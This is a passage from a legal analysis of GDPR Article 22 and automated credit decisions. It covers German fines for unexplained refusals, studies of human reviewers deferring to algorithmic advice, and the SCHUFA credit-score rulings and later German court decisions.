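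These judgments by a national court concern particular drivers' requests and do not bind courts in other countries. But other courts are also likely to put the burden of proof on the firm, because the GDPR requires every firm to be able to demonstrate that it follows the rules, and only the firm has the records.

### German fines for unexplained refusals

German authorities have fined two companies over automated refusals of credit, but neither fine was for failing to involve a human reviewer. In May 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000. The bank's software had rejected an online credit card application from a customer with a good credit record and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring method and would not say why it considered him a high credit risk.

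The Berlin authority found breaches of the duty of transparency, the right of access to information and Article 22(3), which contains the right to human intervention. But the conduct it described was the refusal to explain the decision. It noted that the customer could not sensibly contest the decision without knowing the reasons.

In a similar case, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit. When they asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its legal duties to inform them. In both cases the authority took the company's cooperation into account.

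Neither authority publicly objected to software making the refusals, but they may not have approved of it, since an authority can pursue the breach that is easiest to prove. An authority can see from the correspondence with the customer that an explanation is missing, but it needs access to the firm's staff and log files to prove that a review was a sham. A lender weighing the risks would conclude from these two cases that it should write better refusal letters, which costs much less than reviewing every refusal. Better letters may still lead to more human work, because an applicant who learns that the bank counted a stranger's debt against her has a reason to ask for a review.

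### Whether reviewers correct the software

Even reviewers who meet the legal criteria may follow the software when it is wrong. The experiment closest to lending is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany decided which applicants to recommend for a loan or a job. Some received advice from an AI system that the researchers had designed to be fair, others from one that discriminated.

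The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their review did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found similar deference in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them in up to about 90 percent of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters and had no stake in the outcome, so the exact figure may not apply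 to real hiring. But the Joint Research Centre's results with professionals were similar.

People can become more likely to defer to an automated system when disagreeing with it means extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants check an AI system's suggestions for labelling images. Participants who had to correct each error they reported were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than people who trusted it. The task has little to do with credit, but credit officers who must justify each reversal face a similar incentive, as did staff in the Polish job centres.

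Showing an explanation next to the score may not help a lender's reviewers. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the EDPS warns that explanations do not necessarily enable people to recognise when a system is unsuited to a case, and may even cause them to rely on it too much. The score itself can also change what reviewers pay attention to. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, citing Green and Chen (2021), reports that people are more likely to judge something a risk when the result they see includes a risk score.

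There is also good evidence on the other side, from real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, and software gives each report a risk score. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

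The hotline staff had spoken to the caller and could look into the family's records, so they had information the software lacked and could notice when a score did not fit the case. Discrimination is much harder to notice in a single file. A reviewer who sees that one woman was refused needs statistics on many applicants to tell whether the software would have approved a man with the same finances.

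For lending, this suggests that human review is most useful for catching errors in individual files, such as someone else's debt listed under the applicant's name or an income missing a zero, as long as the reviewer can see the payslips or talk to the applicant. It is a poor way to find flaws in the scoring model, which a lender can do better by testing the model on all its past cases.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

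Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they defer to software when it is wrong and override it when it is right. If oversight does not work, he adds, requiring it gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system and defend it by pointing to the human reviewer, who also takes the blame when something goes wrong.

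Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to examine and approve this justification through a democratic process.

In its draft, the Dutch authority cites Green and warns that human intervention can act as a "band-aid" on a process that is already broken. It also cautions that too much attention to the reviewer can distract from whether the decision is ethical or whether an algorithm belongs in the process at all.

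The Allegheny County study shows that reviewers can correct errors under certain conditions, so Green's first argument is too broad if it means that they cannot. A regulator can ask whether a firm meets those conditions. His second argument depends on regulators accepting the mere presence of a reviewer, which the Amsterdam judges refused to do. They required Uber to prove that its reviewers made a difference, and when it could not, having reviewers gave it no protection. Applied this way, the European test already contains part of Green's remedy, because a firm has to produce evidence that its oversight works. Suitable evidence would be how reviewers respond to planted errors and what they decide before they see the score.

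Green wants this evidence before the system goes into use, whereas under Article 22 it usually comes out only if someone complains and an authority or court investigates. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came six years later. In the meantime, a firm with a nominal review process can tell its customers that a person makes the decisions, and few of them can check. His criticism therefore applies better to weak enforcement than to the test itself.

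Human involvement has a purpose besides accuracy, since the Commission's aim in 1990 was to let people take part in such decisions. A person gains something by explaining her situation to an employee who can change the result, even if that employee makes no fewer mistakes than the software. Standing review offers her little of this, because an employee can examine a refusal carefully without speaking to her, whereas a review on request starts with what she has to say.

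## Whether sending only some cases to a person satisfies Article 22

A lender that sends some of its applications to a person satisfies Article 22 for those applications only. The right concerns a decision about one individual, so the lender must comply for each applicant separately. If software alone refuses someone, human review of other applications does not affect whether that refusal complies.

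In MeridianLink's example, a credit officer decides on applicants in the review band, so Article 22's prohibition does not apply to them if the officer has real influence over the decision. Software alone refuses the applicant with an expected bad rate of 12 percent and approves the one at 2 percent. The approval falls under the prohibition only if it has legal or similarly significant effects.

Whoever set the lender's cutoff never considered the refused applicant's case, and the ICO does not count designing the software as involvement in its later decisions. Both points weaken any argument by the lender that people decided about her because they chose the cutoff.

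Having an employee handle every file may not satisfy Article 22 either. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on British law that uses consumer credit as a case study, examines systems that treat a case differently when the software's forecast is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no forecast is highest when the model gives both outcomes equal probability. In one arrangement, the software withholds its uncertain forecasts and an employee decides those cases unaided. She still receives the confident forecasts, and if she routinely confirms them, those decisions may in substance be solely automated, even though her name is on the file.

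### Binns and Veale on decisions with several stages

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how Article 22 applies when a process has several stages, some automated and some manual. It uses stylised examples based on real systems and identifies five complications. One, the problem of the review band, is that a firm's human input may be adequate in general but still leave some people without any.

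Another question is which step counts as the decision. A loan refusal involves a score, a comparison with the cutoff and a letter. If the letter counts as the decision, an employee who sends it may appear to have made the decision, even though the software plainly made the comparison. In SCHUFA, the court has since partly answered this question by accepting that an earlier automated step can itself be the decision.

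Binns and Veale also ask whether an effect has to occur for a decision to count as significant, or whether a possible effect is enough. This matters most for approvals. They also point out that automation early in a process can rule out an outcome before any person is involved, and that a legal test focused on the final step may miss this. For example, if software caps a loan at €4,000 and the credit officer can only approve or refuse that amount, a larger loan has been ruled out before she reviews the application.

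Software can also end the process before the customer applies for a loan. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ report from an interview that banks occasionally refuse or break off credit advice because the customer's score is too low. The customer may then never apply, and the bank's statistics show no refusal. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ consider withholding access to fully automated credit advice to be a decision in itself under Article 22, even if the advice isn't linked to a loan application.

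Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations in many realistic cases. In a 2022 review for Jotwell, a journal that discusses new legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt finds their argument convincing and considers the focus on the final decision perhaps the most serious of the five problems. She gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. If employees use the estimate when they decide on insurance, housing or credit, the customer falls outside Article 22, because a person makes the final decision.

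In the migration and asylum cases that Palmiotto (2024) examines in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, most systems assist officials without replacing them. She therefore proposes supplementing the GDPR by classifying systems according to what they do and which fundamental rights they affect.

These criticisms mostly concern processes that involve people at some stage. A refusal below the lower cutoff is simpler because software produces the result and the lender sends it out. Lenders therefore can't rely much on the uncertainty that Binns and Veale describe to defend such refusals.

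### Automatic approvals and worse terms

Article 22 probably covers automatic approvals, although Bygrave doubted that the older rule did. Binns and Veale note that the directive on data protection in law enforcement refers to an "adverse" legal effect, but the GDPR does not. According to Palmiotto, they infer from this that the legislators meant the GDPR to cover all legal and significant effects "regardless of their valence", and she agrees.

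The history of the rule supports the view that Article 22 covers favourable decisions. The 1995 directive let software decide on a contract if the person got what she had asked for. That exception would have been pointless if the rule had not covered favourable decisions, and the GDPR dropped it. On the other hand, recital 71's lending example is a refusal, and an applicant who gets the loan she wanted seems to need little protection.

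The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) also applies Article 22 to favourable decisions. Its October 2024 advice to the finance ministry, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, concerns software that selects tax returns for manual checks. Relying partly on the Amsterdam judgments on Uber and Ola, the authority considers whether this type of decision could significantly affect people, rather than whether a particular decision did. This reading has a practical advantage because a firm must tell applicants about automated decisions when it collects their data, before it knows whom the software will approve.

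The authority adds that legal effects always count, but factual effects must be significant. A loan contract obliges the borrower to repay with interest, which is a legal effect whatever the amount. A lender could reply that its software only makes an offer, and that the borrower changes her own legal position by accepting it. This argument is reasonable if the offer matches her request.

It is much weaker if the terms are worse. An applicant might ask for €10,000 over five years at 6 percent. If the software offers her the loan at 12 percent, her monthly payment rises from €193 to €222 and she pays about €1,750 more in total. If it offers €4,000 instead, it has refused most of her request. If she turns down either offer, she is left without a loan, just as if the software had refused her outright, but the lender may still record the offer as an approval.

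It is unclear how much worse the terms must be before the effect becomes significant. A lender might argue that a dissatisfied applicant can go to a competitor. In June 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg accepted a similar argument against a man who blamed his credit score for losing access to an online account and a subscription to the Deutschland-Ticket, a monthly public transport pass. The court found no significant effect, because he could buy the pass through prepaid options and online retailers typically offered other ways to pay.

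Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ object that this reasoning narrows the protection, and that it cannot apply to loan refusals anyway. Recital 71 names the refusal of an online credit application, with no condition about whether the applicant had alternatives. They are right about refusals, but the recital does not mention price, so the Nuremberg argument is more likely to succeed for a lender that charges more than for one that refuses.

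Approvals can also be wrong, and review on request will rarely catch these errors. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, cite Binns's point in an earlier article that people who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to contest it. Similarly, a borrower whose loan is too large for her income may not discover the mistake until she cannot make the payments.

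### Whether referring a case is a decision

The choice to refer a case to a person can also be a decision, but it usually has too little effect to fall under the prohibition. Pels Rijcken's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), legal advice from the Dutch state's attorney, describes an example in which software selects tax returns for staff to review. The selection rules use criteria such as high deductions relative to income, a first claim for mortgage interest, earlier fines, or many people registered at one address. The rules often select more returns than the staff can handle, and a second automated selection then takes staff capacity into account.

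The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens regards any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual as a decision, including whether to send a tax return for a manual check. It then considers how serious the consequences are. A light, routine check normally does not affect someone significantly, either through the extra time and effort or through the higher chance that the tax service finds an error. Consequences that last, recur or carry over into other contexts may be significant. If an agency automatically stores or shares the result for other purposes without meaningful human intervention, the effect will quickly be significant, and the agency then needs a specific law.

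In 2020, a Dutch court ruled on SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that submitting a risk report about someone had no legal effect but did significantly affect that person. The court did not decide whether Article 22 applied, because it was examining the legislation under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgment therefore supports the authority on how serious a report's effects can be, but not on whether a report counts as an automated decision.

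A legal challenge in Britain could have tested the argument that software only allocates cases. Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined those at the higher levels more closely. Palmiotto recounts that two organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", but stopped using it before a court heard the case.

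A referral that delays a loan applicant by a day and requires two more payslips resembles the light tax check. If the lender also records a suspicion of fraud and passes it on to other firms, the consequences are closer to those of a SyRI report. Referral can be unfair even when it falls outside Article 22. Models' predictions tend to be less certain for people from groups with little data, and *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that these applicants therefore go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which employee gets the file. Under British equality law this may be indirect discrimination unless the lender can justify it, for instance by showing that recalibrating the model would not have worked.

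According to the Dutch authority, deciding not to select a tax return has no significant effect, because the taxpayer simply avoids a check. A lender cannot apply that reasoning to a loan applicant below the lower cutoff, because she is refused without a person reviewing her case.

The authority's advice is not binding, and the authority had not investigated how the tax service's software works in practice. The government said in an answer published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025) that the standards for automated risk selection had not yet settled. In August 2025, the authority urged the tax service to produce a plan by December for testing its selection tools against the law, including Article 22 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

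### Four ways to divide the work

A lender can put human reviewers at four points in its process. The table assumes that their review is meaningful and that approvals count as significant decisions.

| Which cases a person sees | What the prohibition covers | Exception the lender needs | Human review that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | Nothing | None | Every case |
| Every refusal | Approvals | One that covers approvals | Every refusal, plus approvals that borrowers contest |
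| Only the band | Approvals and refusals outside the band | One that covers both | The band, plus other applicants who ask |
| Only those who ask | Every decision | One that covers every decision | Applicants who ask |

If approvals do not count as decisions under Article 22, a lender that has a person decide every refusal needs no exception. The table's other entries for refusals stay the same. A law that authorises automated decisions may require more review than the table shows.

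Lazcoz and de Hert point out that a firm with no exception under Article 22 must involve a person before the decision takes effect. Suppose a lender refuses applicants at once and has employees recheck all the refusals the next morning. The lender still needs an exception, because the refusals took effect before anyone reviewed them. It could avoid needing one by telling applicants that it will answer the next day and having employees check the refusals before it sends them.

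The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence, which Lazcoz and de Hert discuss, gives examples of several forms of human oversight. In one, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. In another, an AI system may reject a credit card application as long as human review is possible afterwards. This differs greatly from the "flesh and blood" study of 1992. The White Paper was a policy document and did not examine which exception would permit the refusal, but it suggests that the Commission no longer thought a person had to be involved before every refusal of credit.

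### Having a person decide every refusal

Article 22's prohibition could best sustain standing human review if software approved applications and only people refused them. Better scoring can shrink the band of uncertain cases, but a person would still have to take part in every refusal, however high the predicted risk of default. This also applies to refusals under fixed rules, so an employee would have to look at an applicant with an unpaid bill on her credit bureau record.

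Public authorities already send only some cases to a person. Palmiotto describes the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. If the automated checks find nothing, the system issues the authorisation. If they produce a hit, officials in the responsible country process the application and decide. Norway's immigration directorate automates only positive decisions on certain family immigration and citizenship applications, and caseworkers assess the rest. By contrast, a caseworker handles every application for an ordinary EU visa.

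These examples weaken a lender's claim that automated refusals are necessary for a contract. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ are fairly sympathetic to that claim, because banks process thousands of applications a day and fully reviewing each one by hand could be impossible in practice. But that doesn't rule out having a person review every refusal. A lender can fairly reply that it has to make a profit on its applications and an immigration authority does not.

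If the prohibition covers approvals, the lender would still need an exception for them. Contractual necessity is easier to argue for approvals than for refusals, and consent is more plausible here than elsewhere in lending. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ doubt that consent is usually valid, because the lender has more power, the software is opaque and the applicant has no real alternative. Here, though, staff who already handle refusals can also decide for anyone who withholds consent, and an applicant gives up little if she agrees only to an automatic approval on the terms she requested.

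Another advantage is that a reviewer who sees only the files the software would have refused cannot make those applicants worse off, whereas a reviewer of files in the band can refuse someone the software would have approved. *Unequal Uncertainty* describes such refusals as especially troubling, because the reason may be prejudice. According to the paper, most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. But it cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang for this, a study of bail judges, so the evidence about lenders is weaker than the paper suggests.

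A lender that counts only outright rejections as refusals can reduce their number by offering small loans at high rates, or by turning people away in an online eligibility check before they apply. Employees would never see these cases, although these people may be no better off than if the software had rejected them. A regulator would need to compare what people asked for with what they received, including those who never completed an application.

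Staffing is a further difficulty. When the Dutch tax service has too many returns to check, it can let software shorten the list, and the returns the software drops are accepted unchecked. If a lender did this with refusals, some would go out without human review and fall under the prohibition again. A lender with too many refusals to review therefore has to hire more reviewers, make applicants wait, approve more of them or spend less time on each file. Spending less time on each file is the cheapest option and the most likely to turn the review into a formality.

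A lender has to accept these costs only if no exception in Article 22(2) covers its automated refusals. If one does, the lender may stop routinely sending even the cases in the band to a person, and have a person review a refusal only when the applicant requests it.

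## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score is itself the decision

A lender that lets software refuse applicants usually gets part of its information from a credit bureau, and Article 22 can apply to the bureau too. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that a bureau's score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The bureau then needs an exception under Article 22(2), or clients who rely less on its scores. A lender can rely less on a score by having an employee weigh other facts about the applicant, but also by giving its software more data.

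### The refused loan

Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* summarises the case and reprints the judgment. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal which factors it had counted or how heavily, because it considered them a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

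OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she took it to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The Wiesbaden judges doubted SCHUFA's account of who decides. They found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, they observed that banks did so even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile.

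They also saw a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made the decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In October 2021 they asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could count as a decision.

### The "draws strongly" test

The Court of Justice agreed with the Wiesbaden judges. It considered the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. The Court based the third condition, a significant effect, on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks nearly always refuse applicants with poor scores.

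The court held that a credit bureau makes an automated individual decision when it automatically calculates, from someone's personal data, how likely she is to meet her payment commitments, and a third party that receives this value "draws strongly" on it "to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship" with her. The test can therefore cover a bank's cancellation of an existing customer's overdraft because her score has fallen, as well as refused loans.

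The Court adopted this reading partly to prevent circumvention of Article 22. With three parties involved, treating the score as only preparation for the decision would let the bureau avoid Article 22 even though its automated score had largely settled the outcome. The woman would then have no right to an explanation from the bureau, the only firm able to give one.

Noguera states that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ, though the judgment does not mention one. The employee's role matters to anyone hoping that the ruling will lead to more human review. Before the ruling, Noguera writes, firms generally assumed that Article 22 did not apply if a person took the last step. The Court's test depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, regardless of who makes the final decision. If a credit officer has full authority to approve loans but still refuses nearly everyone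 with a poor score, the bureau's score can count as a decision despite her involvement.

About two years later, PayTechLaw reported that the Wiesbaden court had still not issued its final judgment, in which it must decide whether Germany's existing scoring provision qualifies as an exception.

### Objections to the test

Lawyers and lenders have mostly complained that the test is vague. The judgment in German, the language of the case, uses the word *maßgeblich*. Börsen-Zeitung's *The Schufa verdict is moderate, immoderate, substantial* cites dictionary synonyms that range from "weighty" to "definitive". A score that counts for a third of a lender's assessment is weighty but hardly definitive, so the choice of synonym could decide a case. SCHUFA made the same complaint in a position paper for German legislators, *BDSG-Novelle unter den Maßgaben des Koalitionsvertrages umsetzen* (SCHUFA, 2025),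 which describes the word as a new legal term that has created considerable uncertainty.

A more basic difficulty is that the bureau's legal position depends on what another firm does with its score. SCHUFA might send the same score to two lenders, one that refuses everyone below a cutoff and one that treats the score as a minor factor. Only the score sent to the first lender would be a decision under Article 22. A bureau often does not know how a client uses its scores, but it chooses its clients and writes their contracts, so it can ask them more easily than the applicant can.

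The Court also did not examine how much banks rely on scores. It accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding, as it normally does with a national court's facts. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), that state's data protection authority, offers some support for the finding. It wrote that when a bureau tells a bank that a customer is only moderately creditworthy, the bank treats this as an unquestionable fact and usually refuses the loan. The authority gave no figures, however, and practice probably varies a good deal between a €2,000 online loan and a mortgage.

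The court's reasoning may apply well beyond credit bureaus. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, the German think tank cep considers it transferable to other forms of profiling and possibly to recommendations that AI systems prepare for human decision-makers. Noguera expects effects in health, insurance, housing and employment. An employer that buys candidate rankings from a software company would then face the same question about how strongly it draws on them.

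### Relying less on the score without involving a person

The only exceptions open to a credit bureau are the applicant's explicit consent and a law that authorises the score, because the bureau has no loan contract with her. It was doubtful whether Germany had a valid law of this kind until § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. Having an employee take a real part in calculating every score would satisfy Article 22, but it would defeat the purpose of a statistical product sold in bulk. The remaining option is for the bureau's clients to give the score less weight.

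They can do this with or without people, as the table shows. It assumes that the decisions have significant effects.

| How the lender decides | Is the bureau's score a decision? | Is the lender's decision solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below a cutoff on the bureau's score | Yes | Yes |
| An employee signs whatever the score suggests | Yes | Yes |
| An employee has real influence but gives the score decisive weight | Probably | No |
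| Software combines the score with income and account data, and the score counts for little | Probably not | Yes |
| An employee treats the score as one factor among several | Probably not | No |

In the fourth row, the lender changes its software in a way that could help the bureau, though still nobody reads an application. Suppose 200 of the lender's 1,000 applicants have a poor bureau score, and its software refuses 190 of them. That is 95 percent, a rate much like the one the Wiesbaden judges found. The lender then adds income, spending and account data to its model. The new software refuses 110 of the 200, along with 80 applicants with better scores whom the old software would have approved, so the total number of refusals stays the same. Because a poor score now leads to refusal in 55 percent of cases, the bureau can argue that the lender no longer draws strongly on the score.

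This change may well improve the lender's decisions, because the bureau's score leaves out income. But no person reviews the application, so nobody would notice if the applicant's income were missing a zero.

The bureau's argument also has a weakness, because some of the 110 would have received the loan with a better score. For them, the score may have decided the outcome even though it has less influence on average. The judgment does not specify whether to measure reliance across all of a lender's applicants or for one person. The Wiesbaden finding about "almost all cases" concerns a general practice, while most German courts have since examined the individual refusal.

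Some of the additional data may also overlap with the score. SCHUFA often sends clients a person's payment defaults together with a score that already reflects them. A lender could stop using the score, refuse everyone with a recorded default, and still refuse many of the same people. In iff's survey, refusing anyone with a negative entry was even more common than relying mainly on the score. The test therefore poses little threat to a bureau that sells such entries, but it doesn't make a person any more likely to look at these applicants' files.

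In these cases, Article 22 still applies to the lender's own refusal, so the applicant is still protected, but through obligations on the lender rather than the bureau. The lender can at least try to rely on the contract exception and offer human review only on request.

### What SCHUFA and its clients did after the ruling

SCHUFA welcomed the judgment, saying that it clarified how companies may use scores. Aussiedlerbote's *Benchmark for creditworthiness court restricts influence of Schufa score* quotes its statement that "overwhelming feedback" from clients showed scores to be important to them but generally not the only decisive factor. SCHUFA's published material does not make clear whether it formally asked clients to confirm that they did not rely heavily on the score. The statement would not settle the legal question, because a factor can be decisive without being the only one.

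In later lawsuits, SCHUFA cited its contracts. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment by a regional court in Bavaria, records SCHUFA's claim that it had forbidden clients to process the score further by automated means. Taken literally, that would prevent a lender's software from comparing the score with a cutoff. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg described the contracts differently, saying that SCHUFA makes sure clients do not base decisions exclusively on the score. A lender could comply with that clause by adding one minor criterion and still draw strongly on the score.

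Neither court reported that SCHUFA checked whether its clients followed these clauses. Unless someone checks, the clauses are weak evidence of how a bank decides, though they do let SCHUFA shift blame to the bank.

There appear to be no published figures on whether any lenders hired reviewers, widened a review band or added data to their models because of the ruling. PayTechLaw advises that lenders wanting to avoid relying decisively on the score should be able to demonstrate a holistic assessment in which it plays only a supporting role. They should also document its weight compared with other criteria. PayTechLaw says this "may also include documented human involvement", making human involvement optional.

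Lenders have also had little reason to hurry. PayTechLaw reported that people had until then sued only SCHUFA. The prevailing view among German legal scholars is that a lender that receives an unlawfully calculated score does not automatically break the law by using it, although its legal position is worse if it knows the score is unlawful.

From spring 2026, SCHUFA gradually introduced a new score with twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent. Blasek (2025), in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, lists the European rulings among the reasons for the change, along with criticism of black-box scoring and political demands for new legislation. Complaints continued, and in June Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) published a report on them, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), which covers how transparent and comprehensible the new score is. A clearer score helps people understand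 a refusal, but it adds no human review and does not affect how heavily a bank relies on the score.

### What a bureau has to explain

The Court of Justice returned to credit scores on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet. Under the GDPR, someone affected by an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court had to explain how much information they must be given.

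It held that the bureau must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Pfitzer (2026), a German lawyer, describes the limits of this duty in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. The bureau does not have to provide a complex formula or describe every step in the calculation, but the person must be able to understand which of their data it used and how. If the bureau objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or authority has to weigh the two sides' interests, so the bureau cannot simply refuse.

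The Bayreuth judges turned this into an unusually concrete order. For each item of data, SCHUFA had to tell the claimant what her score would have been without it. If her score was 60 and would have been 90 without one unpaid bill, she would know that the bill was worth disputing. Removing one of three similar defaults may make no difference, because the other two are enough to keep the score low, so the judges also required SCHUFA to group such items and give the score without the whole group.

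Such an explanation makes a later human review more useful, because the applicant can tell the reviewer what to look at. It may also lead more people to request a review. But the applicant is entitled to the explanation only if an automated decision has taken place. When the explanation has to come from a credit bureau, she must first show that a lender drew strongly on the score, and German courts disagreed for almost three years about how she could do that.

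### German courts on who must prove reliance

In the Bayreuth case, a woman had applied to several banks for small consumer loans, typically of €2,500 or €3,000, and all of them refused. A few mentioned her SCHUFA score, and the others gave no reason. The judges presumed that the banks had relied on the score, because the banks had paid for it and SCHUFA has a central role in the German credit market. They found it hard to follow SCHUFA's argument that its product was not decisive for the clients who buy it.

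The judges also thought it would be "highly unusual" in largely automated mass business for a lender to examine a refusal individually after a bad SCHUFA report. For larger loans, they expected lenders to treat the score as one criterion among several. These were assumptions about how banks work, and the court heard no evidence from the banks. The assumptions are plausible for small online loans, and they suggest that the judges did not believe human review of such refusals was common.

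The court found that no exception applied and awarded the woman €3,000 in damages. It also found that SCHUFA offered no way for a person to intervene in the calculation of a score. The woman could dispute individual entries in her file, but the judges regarded that as a separate right. They did not say what a SCHUFA employee should do when reviewing a score. The employee could remove a debt that belonged to someone else, but could not consider the applicant's income, because SCHUFA does not have that information. If the employee raised the score by hand, it would no longer be the statistical forecast that the lender had paid for.

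Other regional courts ruled against SCHUFA. PayTechLaw reports that the court in Bamberg prohibited it from producing the claimant's score solely by automated means and awarded €1,000. The court in Leipzig found that even an abstract risk of decisive reliance on the score was enough. SCHUFA said it would appeal against all three judgments.

The higher regional courts were much stricter with claimants. In the Nuremberg case, SCHUFA had reported a man to three banks as a "very critical risk", with probabilities of payment of 1.93 or 3.92 percent. He argued from general experience that people with such scores do not get credit. The judges accepted that their chances are often slim but did not think this proved that the score was the reason. One bank that refused him an overdraft had also learned from SCHUFA of two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, which would normally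 be enough for a refusal. The judges added that income and assets matter more than past payments in a bank's decision on a loan, and that the bank has to establish these for itself.

The Nuremberg judges placed the whole burden of proof on the claimant because they thought SCHUFA knew no more than he did about how banks decide. This is doubtful, since SCHUFA has a contract with each bank and can ask them, as the Bayreuth judges pointed out. The Nuremberg judges had a better objection to the Leipzig approach. A bureau can never rule out that some client will rely on its score, so if an abstract risk were enough, the condition that the lender actually draws strongly on the score would mean very little.

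The Nuremberg court's order also takes a lenient view of human review. It says a decision is not solely automated if a person with the necessary information and competence takes responsibility for it, and that this person need only pick out implausible results. Under this view, a lender with 300 refusals might have an employee scan a list and open the ten that look odd. The ICO, by contrast, wants a reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision. The order announced that the court intended to dismiss the appeal, and the outcome did not depend on this point, so a lender would be unwise to base its process on it.

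Another Bavarian appeal court, in *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025), treated the calculation of a score as a purely internal matter that affects nobody by itself. It also held that courts must examine reliance on the score case by case, so a claimant cannot obtain a general ban on automated scoring.

Three weeks before Germany's highest civil court ruled on the question, Ruth Janal (2026) argued in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that the German civil courts had mostly carried on with "business as usual" since the European judgments of 2023 and 2025. She writes that they found new arguments for their old results instead of reconsidering their view of credit scoring, and so failed in their duty to make EU law effective. She suggests that they could have looked at France, where private bureaus may not collect data on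 consumers.

Her criticism fits the appeal courts' approach to proof very well. A claimant who had to show what happened inside a bank, without access to its files or help from the bureau, had a right he could hardly ever use. Her criticism fits the Bayreuth, Bamberg and Leipzig judgments less well, because those courts had departed from earlier practice. The French comparison shows that a credit market can function without such bureaus, but the Court of Justice did not require doing without them and allowed scoring under an exception.

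### The Federal Court of Justice's judgments of 21 October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four SCHUFA cases together (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the legal reasoning is almost identical in all four. Each claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023 with a table of the scores it had sent to clients over the previous year, and wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated them.

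Pfitzer describes one of the letters, which gave a man's probability of payment for each enquiry and rated groups of data, such as earlier payment problems and the length of his credit history. The probability varied between 2.13 and 22.43 percent for enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain why. The letter also stated a "base score" of 20.22 percent.

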